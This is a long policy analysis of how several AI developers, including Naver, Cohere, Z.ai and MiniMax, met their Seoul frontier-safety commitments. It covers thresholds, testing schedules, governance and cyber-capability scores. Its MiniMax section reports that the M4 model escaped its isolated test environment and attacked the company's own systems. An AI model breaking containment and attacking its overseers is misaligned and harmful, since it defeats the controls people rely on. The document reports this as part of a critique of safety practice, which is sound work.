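The framework belongs to a set of policies for developers across the G42 group, and the review committee serves all of the group's companies. The framework should therefore cover a subsidiary's model if it is advanced enough. G42 doesn't explain how the framework applies to a model that a subsidiary builds with outside partners, or how it decides which models count as frontier.

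Jais, an Arabic-language model that G42's subsidiary Inception developed with partners, is the only large language model named in the transparency report. It appears there because people in a G42 training programme contributed 14 billion tokens (units of text) of Arabic to it. The report doesn't cover whether G42 regards Jais as a frontier model or how it did on the preliminary tests that the framework calls for.

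Quite possibly, no G42 model was anywhere near a threshold. If so, publishing the result would have taken little effort. If G42 had cleared a model by comparing it with a more capable one, as its framework allows, it could have named both models and given their scores in a few lines.

### Promises and public evidence

For Amazon, the table covers the Nova models, and for G42 it covers the period up to the October 2025 report.

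| Company | Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Test a frontier model's full abilities before release | Tests of Premier and Nova 2 in all three risk areas, though filters were on during some of the Premier tests |
| Amazon | Test whether safeguards hold | Refusal rates for Premier on biology questions, but no separate safeguards evaluation in either detailed report |
| Amazon | Report models that exceed a threshold to senior leaders | Amazon concluded that no Nova model had crossed one, so the duty did not arise |
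| Amazon | Publish test information with each frontier launch | A detailed report on Premier more than two months after launch; conclusions on Nova 2 at launch, and a detailed report on Lite the following month |
| Amazon | Publish reports on the other Nova 2 models when they reach general release | Pro and Omni were still in preview in mid-2026 |
| Amazon | Revisit the framework at least once a year | No revised version appears to be public, though a review may have left the text unchanged |
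| G42 | Match safeguards to a model's capabilities | Four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security, but no published level for any named model |
| G42 | Have a board oversee frontier models | Four named members in February 2025; a committee with a wider remit and no named members in October |
| G42 | Carry out internal governance audits | No audit results in the transparency report |
| G42 | Commission external reviews every year | Still a plan in October 2025, before the first was due |
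| G42 | Publish a yearly transparency report with safety insights and risk assessments | First report in October 2025, with no risk assessment or threshold test for a named model |

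## Naver and Cohere: frameworks written around their own products

Amazon and G42 adapted a template that the leading labs had designed to prevent catastrophes, whereas Naver and Cohere wrote mostly about the risks of their own products. Naver sells consumer services and Cohere sells business software. Naver's first framework also included a schedule of tests for loss of control and a rule against releasing some systems, but the version that replaced it in July 2026 has neither. Cohere's rule for deciding when a model is ready to launch compares it with earlier models and sets no limit on severe harm.

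### Naver's first framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using AI against its intended purpose, for example to develop biochemical weapons. Human disempowerment is a surprising priority for the owner of a search engine, and neither Amazon nor G42 set a threshold for it.

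Naver uses a different tool for each risk. For loss of control, it uses a scale to sort AI systems into three classes. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver aimed to test these every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. "Future AI" would get a testing schedule once its abilities were clearer. "Hyperscale AI", the least advanced class, had no testing cycle.

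Naver doesn't say which class its HyperCLOVA X models belong to, but at the end of the document it describes the Korean-language model it built as "hyperscale". If it was using the word in the same sense, the quarterly tests never applied to that model. The passage is missing from the English version that Naver posted online in August 2024, so Naver may have added it later.

For misuse, Naver uses a matrix that classifies a system by whether its purpose is general or special and by how much it needs safety guardrails.

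| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it | Risk identified: withhold it until Naver has taken further safety measures |
| Special purpose | Risk identified: open it only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy it |

Naver's press release of 17 June 2024 gives the development of biochemical materials as an example of a special purpose. Naver would make a system for that work available only to people with the right qualifications. It would release a general chatbot with the special abilities blocked.

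Taken by itself, the "do not deploy" cell is stricter than anything Amazon or G42 promised, because no safeguard can lift the ban. But Naver describes cases in that cell as possible "in theory", and in its press release it promises only to hold back any system with a high need for guardrails, whatever its purpose, until it has reduced the risks enough. Naver makes the same conditional promise for general-purpose systems.

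Naver also doesn't define a "high" need for guardrails. Staff from different teams estimate how likely harm is, but the document sets no test score or level of ability that would settle a disagreement between them. Suppose a new version of HyperCLOVA X gives a chemistry student accurate but incomplete advice on making a toxin. Under the framework, one team could call the need for guardrails high and hold the model back, while another could call it low because the student would still fail.

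Naver seems to have planned the document before it signed the Seoul commitments. On the day of the announcement, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the summit about the need for AI models that respect each region's culture and values. The Asia Business Daily's headline, "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June", already gave the month of publication. Early planning helps explain how Naver finished in under four weeks, and may also explain why the framework fits the pledge's list of contents so loosely.

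### Testing every three months

The leading labs' earliest policies also tied testing to the growth of a model, as Naver's did.

| Company | Growth that triggers a test | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major advance in algorithms | As often as needed |
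| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold increase in effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning |
| Naver, June 2024 | Sixfold rise in performance | Three months |

Naver's trigger was the least precise. A sixfold rise in performance is hard to define, since a model that already answers 20% of a test's questions correctly can't become six times better at it. Naver suggests using computing power as an indicator, which makes the rule workable. But Google DeepMind's measure, effective compute, also accounts for better algorithms, so a model that improved a great deal without more computing power could trigger a test at Google DeepMind but not at Naver.

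The labs' tests also had a clearer purpose. They tested often so that a model wouldn't pass a dangerous threshold between one test and the next. Naver had no threshold for loss of control and named no test for it. It wrote that it would "look for signs of alarm", but didn't say what those signs were or what it would do about them.

METR credited Naver with both a testing schedule and a condition for halting deployment, but the schedule applied only to loss of control and the condition only to misuse. Naver therefore didn't say what it would do if a quarterly test had a bad result, or how often it would check whether a model could help make a weapon. It could have fixed much of this by applying the schedule and the matrix to both risks.

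### From models to services

*AI Safety Framework 2.0* (Naver, 2026) replaced this system on 7 July 2026. Naver now calls the 2024 version "Beta", a label that appears in neither the original press release nor the August 2024 web version. The old document is still on Naver's website under its original title, but Naver has edited it at least once, since it lists the AI Safety Center as its manager and Naver set up that center only in March 2026.

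Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is adding AI to its existing services, including a shopping agent and a search feature called AI Tab, and the same model can pose different risks in each. Second, many of these services now combine several models, some from other companies, so checking one model can miss problems that arise from the combination. Third, Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented the new version at a forum in Seoul. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) reports that Song said the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people.

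Naver's new framework sorts risks by who needs protection and which value is threatened. The groups are users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. This makes nine combinations, such as the economic value of users or the physical safety of society, but Naver gives no examples of risks for any of them.

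Naver then rates each service by its field, how widely people use it, and how much harm it could do. Services in a "special domain" (the areas of high-impact AI listed in the Korean law) get the highest rating if their expected impact is high. Naver assesses their impact before launch and continues to evaluate them afterwards. A special-domain service with a low impact, or a general service with a high one, gets a middle rating, and Naver sets up suitable safety measures in advance. For general services with a narrow use and a low impact, it sets up basic measures and deals with any further problems after launch.

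| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Mostly models | Services, including those that combine models |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example | Nine combinations of people and values |
| Capability thresholds | None | None |
| Testing | For frontier AI, every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before launch and "ongoing" afterwards, with no interval |
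| Strictest response | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |
| Office in charge | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |

Version 2.0 doesn't mention loss of control or biochemical weapons. Naver writes that it built the new categories on the misuse risks from 2024, so such weapons could still fall under the category for the physical safety of society. But if Naver's general search assistant could help someone make a biochemical weapon, it would get only the middle rating, because Naver reserves the highest for special domains. The 2024 matrix would have required Naver to withhold the assistant until the company had dealt with the danger. Under version 2.0, Naver decides whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish the standards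 or promise to withhold a service that fails.

The move to services is less of a break than the new name suggests. In the Korean text of the first framework, Naver (2024) already defined "AI systems" to include both models and services, but the English version leaves this out. Naver could have added the checks on services while keeping the tests for models.

The new version is clearer about governance. Service teams apply the rules, the AI Safety Center supports and checks them, and the board makes the final decisions. The board had that role in 2024 too, but Naver now describes the safety center as a dedicated, independent office. The center is in the chief corporate responsibility officer's department. Its predecessor reported directly to the chief executive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. But the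 older office was also responsible for advancing Naver's AI technology, so the new arrangement probably makes it easier for safety staff to object to a launch.

### Naver's published tests

The original schedule was in force for a little over two years, long enough for eight rounds of quarterly tests. Naver doesn't appear to have published any results or confirmed that the tests took place. It may have run them privately or concluded that it had no frontier model to test, and it could have told the public which in one sentence.

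Most of what Naver has published concerns what its models say to users. In April 2024, two months before the framework, it released a technical report in which HyperCLOVA X scored best for harmlessness among the models compared, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. That month Naver also held a public red-teaming contest in which participants tried to get harmful answers in seven areas, including bias, disinformation and cyberattacks. It also tests HyperCLOVA X with Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions, and has made parts of this research public. Foreign developers are unlikely to do this work for Korean, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could help with a weapon or escape human control.

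Naver's Self-Regulation Committee publishes an even broader yearly report on how the company protects users and businesses on its platform, including how it uses AI, according to AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*. Naver has also presented its safety policies at the United Nations in Geneva and helped MLCommons, an industry consortium, develop a safety benchmark.

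In version 2.0 of its framework, Naver promises to report regularly on its safety work through publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report". No such report appears to be public yet. The best evidence that Naver applies the new framework is Lee's report that the company reviewed AI Tab at every stage from design to launch. That claim comes from Naver, which hasn't said what the review found or whether the product changed as a result.

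### Cohere's business risks

Cohere presented its framework as part of its response to the Seoul commitments. In the announcement, *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments already face. The *Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* itself has five components:

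- Risk identification, which covers harmful answers, misuse, and attacks on Cohere's own systems.
- Risk assessment and mitigation, including layered security, filtered training data, and "Safety Modes" that let a customer choose how strictly a model limits its answers.
- Risk assurance, meaning benchmarks, red-teaming, outside attempts to break into the software, and tests by customers.
- Transparency, mostly through documentation for each model.
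- Research and work with outsiders, such as giving academics cheaper access to models.

Cohere judges a harm by how likely and how severe it would be in the setting where a customer uses the model. It illustrates the method with four examples.

| Possible harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A model summarises CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
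| Insecure code | A model writes code for developers who handle company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

This is a sensible way to set priorities for business software. A bank is much more likely to have trouble with biased hiring than with an employee writing malware on a work computer. But Cohere rates the two most severe harms as unlikely only because employers usually control what staff do with company systems. It acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

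Cohere also doesn't tie the table to any decision. It doesn't say which combination of likelihood and severity would be too risky, or what it would do if the likelihood of malware rose from low to medium.

Cohere thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on how technology affects people's rights and society, for reviewing its framework. Amazon and G42 thanked METR instead, and the focus of each company's document matches the interests of its advisers.

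#### When Cohere considers a model ready

Under Cohere's release rule, which it calls its "bright line", a model is safe enough to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier models. If a new version gives more hateful answers than the last one, for example, Cohere investigates and fixes the problem before launch.

Outsiders could check this rule if Cohere published the scores, whereas they couldn't check Naver's "high" need for guardrails. The rule also gives Cohere a reason to delay a bad model. But it doesn't set the threshold for intolerable risk that the companies promised in Seoul, because it depends entirely on how safe the last model was. If that model was dangerous, an equally dangerous successor would pass. A series of models could also get slightly worse each time without any single decline being "significant".

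A more serious problem is that the rule detects declines in a model's performance, although capability thresholds are meant to detect improvements. Suppose a new model refuses requests for malware as often as its predecessor but writes far more effective malware when it complies. It would pass, because its refusal rate hasn't fallen and its coding has improved, even though each failure to refuse would now do more harm.

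Naver's board makes the final decision on a launch. At Cohere, the chief scientist makes it, with authority from the chief executive, after the team that builds the models runs the last evaluation. Naming one official makes responsibility clear, but Cohere doesn't mention any committee that could overrule the decision.

#### Weapons and autonomy

Cohere leaves several of the dangers that worried the leading labs out of its assurance process, including radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous research, self-replication and help with biological weapons. It doesn't deny that these matter in the long run, but it objects that the evidence is poor. It argues that studies of biological risk cover only access to information, not the other steps an attacker would need to complete, and don't systematically compare language models with other tools such as the internet. Cohere therefore limits its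 assurance work to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere had a point about the evidence. Amazon's 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier had some of the same weaknesses.

But weak evidence about a danger is a reason to do better studies, not to conclude that the danger is small. Amazon's later uplift study of Nova 2 Lite found that the model gave meaningful help with radiological weapons, one of the dangers Cohere had set aside. Cohere's models may not do the same, but the study shows that a company can measure such help.

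Waiting for observable harm is reasonable when the harm is common and a company can correct it, as with a biased CV summary. It works badly for a rare catastrophe, because the first harm the company clearly observes might be the catastrophe itself.

Cohere's position hasn't changed much since. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told reporters in May 2026 that the real risks included disruption to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure (The Star, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, 2026). Pineau also said that staff don't spend much time on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave the company's slogan as "ROI (return on investment) over AGI". In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, challenged predictions of doom at a Canadian AI conference (Kervin, *AI companies need to show their work*, 2026).

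Cohere does not appear to have published a second version of its framework. Its *Legal Terms & Policies* page for 2026 still lists the original, alongside *Building trust in AI* (2025), a separate account of its governance published in December 2025. Cohere describes this account as covering the frameworks, practices and policies that guide its work. In June 2025, Cohere (2025) announced certification under ISO 42001 and ISO 27001, international standards for managing AI and information security. Such certification gives customers an outside check on a company's procedures but doesn't set a limit on what a model can do.

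### Command A and Command A+

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its main model of that year, gives results for the model's "default" safety, meaning how it behaves without the instructions a business would normally give it. The model scored 70.4% across several categories of unsafe content, third among the large models tested, just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B. If the score is the share of safe answers, nearly three in ten were unsafe.

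Command A also clearly beat all its rivals when other language models compared its answers with theirs. But when both answers were safe, the judges chose the better one. A model could therefore win by being more helpful, which makes the result less informative about safety.

The default test is useful because it simulates use of the model outside Cohere's own service and outside a business. Cohere evidently expected some people to use the model that way, which fits poorly with a framework that bases likelihood on the controls businesses have in place.

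That assumption became much harder to defend on 20 May 2026, when Cohere released Command A+. Anyone can download the model's weights, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, recorded 86,408 downloads of one version in a single month. The model runs on two NVIDIA H100 chips, so a small group could operate it privately, without an employer watching. Cohere revokes access when customers abuse its own service, but it can't do so when people run the model themselves. The two "low" ratings in Cohere's table therefore don't carry over to this model.

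Command A+ also works better on its own than Command A Reasoning, an earlier model in the same family. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the score rose from 3% to 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and from 37% to 85% on a test of telecommunications customer service that requires the model to use tools. Cohere's documentation says the new model can "autonomously take actions" to solve complex tasks. This is still far from self-replication, but autonomy was one of the subjects Cohere had set aside as speculative. Cohere has since released *North Mini Code*, a smaller open model built for coding agents.

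None of the main pages about Command A+ has a safety score. The launch post compares the model with its predecessors on reasoning, translation, speed and much else, but not on harmful answers. The model card on Hugging Face, the site where people download it, has no safety section. In its developer documentation, Cohere mentions Safety Modes and the removal of harmful material from the training data, but gives no test results.

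Cohere's own rule required it to compare the safety of Command A+ with that of earlier models before launch. In its framework, the company also promised to publish evaluation results and its models' limitations. It may well have run the tests, and it may have reported them somewhere less prominent. But the launch post, documentation and model card don't show whether the model passed Cohere's only test for release, so the company was less open on this point in 2026 than in 2025.

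### The case for starting with the product

Naver and Cohere have good reasons to look first at how people use their products. Tens of millions of people may rely on one of Naver's services for shopping or information, so even a small rate of bad advice can hurt many of them. A model's risk also depends on its use, since the same mistake may be trivial in a shopping assistant and dangerous in a medical one. Naver is right that combining models creates problems that testing a single model can miss, and the common template offers little help with these.

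The two companies can also argue that their models are less capable than the best ones. Cohere compared Command A+ mainly with its own earlier models and other leading open models. If people can already get stronger models elsewhere, a weaker one may add little to the danger from weapons, and a small safety team may do more good by preventing discrimination and data leaks.

These arguments support doing more than the common template requires, but they don't explain why the companies left out what they had promised. Cohere lists customer service and legal documents among its uses, but it also sells to governments. In a June 2025 post about a defence partnership, Cohere (2025) described AI as helping defence and intelligence services with operational planning, and cited its framework as its approach to security. A company with those customers can't dismiss severe misuse simply by calling its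 models business tools.

Naver's problem is different, because a review of a service will find the harms that the service is likely to cause but can miss an ability that nobody has yet used. Naver could train a much stronger model, and its staff would then need to know what the model can do before deciding which services to put it in. In June 2026, a month before it dropped its schedule for testing frontier models, Naver announced a "GW-Scale AI Factory" partnership with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The announcement doesn't show that Naver will train a frontier model, but it is a reason not to stop planning for one.

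The table sets the three documents against the main promises in the Seoul text.

| Promise | Naver, 2024 | Naver, version 2.0 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | No; a "high" need for guardrails has no definition | No | No; compares each model with earlier ones |
| Choose safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds (III) | Guardrails and restricted access, but no threshold to aim for | Measures that depend on the service and its impact | Many safeguards, none tied to a level of danger |
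| Do not deploy if safeguards can't contain the risk (IV) | Yes, but with no testable trigger | Not stated | Only if a model is significantly worse than earlier ones |
| Do not develop in that case (IV) | No | No | No |
| Assign responsibility (VI) | The board decides | The board decides, with support from a dedicated safety office | The chief scientist decides |
| Explain how outsiders take part (VIII) | Universities, users and a public red-teaming contest | Independent experts advise on evaluations and major decisions | Outside security testers, red-teamers and customers |

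Both companies did fairly well on responsibility and on involving outsiders, which any large business can do without knowing much about dangerous AI abilities. They did badly on paragraphs II and IV of the commitments. Cohere titled its document a "Frontier Model Framework", so it can't easily claim that the promises about frontier models didn't apply to it.

The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports Gomez's argument that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe. That is a fair complaint about a pledge in which every company sets its own limits and judges its own models. But outsiders can't take over that work without evidence, and Cohere could start by publishing safety results for Command A+.

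The pledge allowed companies to change their approach as long as they published the change and their reasons. Naver did this for its move from models to services. But it gave no reason for removing loss of control, the quarterly tests or the rule against deployment from its framework, and the new version doesn't mention that they were removed.

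## Zhipu AI and the other signatories that published no framework

Naver and Cohere published documents that outsiders can criticise, but Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, does not appear to have published any safety framework as of December 2026, 22 months after the deadline. It was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories, and its models seem capable enough for the missing framework to matter. GLM-5.2, which it released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

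Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it listed in Hong Kong, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI notes that the company has since announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai.

### What the company told its graders

Zhipu AI has given two incompatible answers about its framework in surveys for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it said that its framework was published and was being implemented (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but the institute found no public framework when it gathered evidence that November. In the 2026 survey, the company answered "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

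When the institute listed the framework as published in late 2025, it was therefore probably repeating the company's own answer, not making a mistake of its own. Zhipu AI may have meant an internal policy or a Chinese pledge it had signed, but it hasn't explained the change.

The 2026 answer dates from the spring, and Z.ai might have published a framework since then in Chinese or in documents for the Shanghai listing. But it doesn't seem to have mentioned one in August, when it had an obvious occasion to do so because it was delaying the release of a model's weights for safety reasons.

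The rest of the survey gives the fullest public account of the company's safety work.

| Subject | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
| Fine-tuning a model to test how dangerous it could become | Biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion and political risks | Deceptive alignment or autonomy |
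| Telling the authorities about a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold | A written policy to notify a regulator | The same |
| Emergencies | Can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours; has a response plan and a duty roster | The same, plus a live drill in the past year |
| Plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control | Exists, but unpublished | Exists, but unpublished |

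The notification policy is the most surprising entry. A company can't notify a regulator that a model has exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk unless it has a way to set that threshold. If the answer is accurate, Z.ai already has part of what it promised in Seoul but has not published it. OpenAI, which has published a framework, told the institute that it had no written policy of this kind.

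Zhipu AI's answers about fine-tuning tests, which matter most for a company that gives away its weights, are less reassuring. In 2025 it reported testing in five areas, including biology and cyberattacks. For its next flagship model it reported testing in only one area, which was neither of those, though it may have tested for those dangers in other ways. The institute can't verify the answers, and none includes results.

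### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's clearest action on severe risk came in August 2026, when it launched GLM-5.3 through its own services but held back the weights for about two weeks. During that time, selected security partners would evaluate the model. The company also published the scores that had worried it, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* sets beside those of its rivals:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
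|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find and confirm flaws in source code | – | 84.5% | – | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: attack hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but it did not intend the model's score for exploiting them to more than double. The Seoul commitments were written for this situation, in which a developer trains for one ability and a dangerous one improves more than it planned. GLM-5.3 also narrowly beat the best American models on CyberGym, which weakens any argument that Z.ai has no frontier model.

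A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The researcher took Zhipu's decision to do so as a sign that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated", according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). That seems fair, since Zhipu noticed a dangerous ability, told the public about it and changed its release plans, which is more than G42 has shown for any named model.

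Still, Z.ai named no score that would trigger another delay and no finding that would make it keep the weights private for good, both of which a framework would have included. Before the evaluation was over, it also announced roughly when it would release the weights, which suggests that it expected a good result. Under paragraph IV of the pledge, it should have decided in advance what it would do if the result was bad.

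Z.ai says it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains the model to reject malicious tasks. As with other open-weight models, these protections are much less effective once people can download the weights.

How much harm this could do is disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably make attacks much worse, though OpenAI competes with those models. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model, did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so the July result offers only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

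GLM-5.3 was unusual in having any dangerous-capability scores at launch. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Z.ai and MiniMax. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

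The 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because early and minor models count as much as flagships. It also covers nine companies together, so Z.ai's own record could be better or worse. But nine sets of results at launch in more than five years is very few, even if only flagships are counted.

Outside assessments have made up for some of what the missing frameworks would have covered. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model was released for public download. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*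 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the uplift that the leading labs measure.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades a small group of leading developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

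The table gives the results for four Seoul signatories. Anthropic had the highest score of the nine companies and Mistral the lowest.

| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | F |
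| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |

Z.ai came fifth, ahead of xAI, which has published a framework. Most of its lead comes from its score on current harms, a domain that covers benchmark results, privacy and past incidents. xAI scored only slightly higher on frameworks. The experts gave Z.ai some credit for having a safety team and signing safety pledges, though one dismissed the pledges as "generic". They gave xAI little more for its framework because nothing in it connects a breached threshold to a decision about release.

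The F for risk assessment is the more informative grade because it covers tests that a company has carried out. The Future of Life Institute found almost nothing from Z.ai to assess. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the GLM-5.3 scores were published, so it did not count them.

Z.ai's overall score was down from 1.12 in the previous edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025. The fall is probably weak evidence about the company, because the institute had added two indicators and a new panellist, and xAI and DeepSeek fell further. The institute acknowledges that the index can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Z.ai helped its score by answering the survey, which Mistral did not do.

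According to the index, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No corporate leader at the other eight companies signed. Zhang has endorsed a much stricter limit than any in the Seoul commitments, but his company has not yet published limits of its own.

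### The Chinese commitments and the Seoul text

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, Zhipu AI signed a second pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), along with sixteen other Chinese companies. The alliance is an industry group that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. 01.AI and MiniMax also signed, two months before they joined the Seoul commitments, so all three Chinese companies in the Seoul group have made both pledges.

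The two texts are so similar that *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. The table compares the two texts for each paragraph of the Seoul commitments.

| Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks across a model's life | Manage risks throughout development and deployment; red-team models before a release or update | Yes |
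| II: set thresholds for intolerable risk and check models against them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | In part |
| III: choose safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Set out measures to reduce risk, with no link to the baselines | In part |
| IV: do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't contain the risk | Nothing | No |
| V: keep investing in the ability to do this | Advance safety research and share the findings | In part |
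| VI: assign responsibility and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams | Mostly |
| VII: be open about how the company does all this | Disclose safety governance measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Mostly |
| VIII: explain how outsiders take part | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders", with no duty to explain how | In part |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Nothing | No |

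The Chinese text requires neither a published framework nor thresholds of the kind promised in Seoul. The "baselines" come closest to such thresholds. A company could set a baseline that worked like a capability threshold, for example by ruling out any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. But it could also set one for offensive language or data leaks, and it has no duty to publish its choice or to stop when a model fails.

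The Chinese commitments are more demanding in other places. Companies promise to guard against poisoned training data, test their infrastructure for weaknesses and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The last promise is directly relevant to Z.ai and has no equivalent in the eight Seoul paragraphs. Companies also promise to red-team before release, without the words "as appropriate" that soften paragraph I of the Seoul text.

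A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The promise does not commit the companies to do anything after the assessment.

The Chinese pledge did not prevent Zhipu AI from keeping the Seoul one. A document naming its baselines, safety leader and tests would have helped the company meet both, because the Chinese pledge also calls on companies to disclose how they govern safety.

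#### Chinese law and guidance

Z.ai also has to follow rules that most other signatories don't. Since August 2023, a Chinese company with a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 national standard lists 31 risks for such assessments, including discrimination, unfair commercial practices and banned content. The Seoul pledge did not provide for advance checks by regulators. But Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend that China require frontier safety policies as well.

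The government's guidance has moved faster than its binding rules. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI shows signs of improving itself and could develop in ways people can't predict or control. Chinese companies have also had a domestic safety framework to draw on since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published theirs. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Z.ai could have adapted it, much as Amazon and G42 adapted the leading labs' frameworks.

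### MiniMax

MiniMax has even less excuse than Z.ai for having no public rules. In December 2026 it unveiled M4, an open-weight model with 2.7 trillion parameters. By the company's account, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking, and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. It also combined several flaws to escape the isolated environment meant to contain it and to attack MiniMax's own systems.

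The company responded by strengthening its internal security and leaving some abilities out of the general release. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company will offer those abilities only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions.

This was a sensible response, and MiniMax was unusually frank about what had happened. But a model that attacks its developer's own infrastructure during testing is a very clear case for paragraphs II to IV. Without a framework, outsiders can't tell which abilities MiniMax considers too dangerous to release, how it removed them, or whether someone with the weights could restore them. MiniMax may have published one since METR's last check, but the coverage of M4 doesn't mention it.

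### Mistral AI

Of the six signatories that published no framework, Mistral is the only one that has probably had to write one, because it signed the European Union's code of practice. It had not made one public by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute also found no published description of how Mistral's models should behave and no public commitment to report serious incidents.

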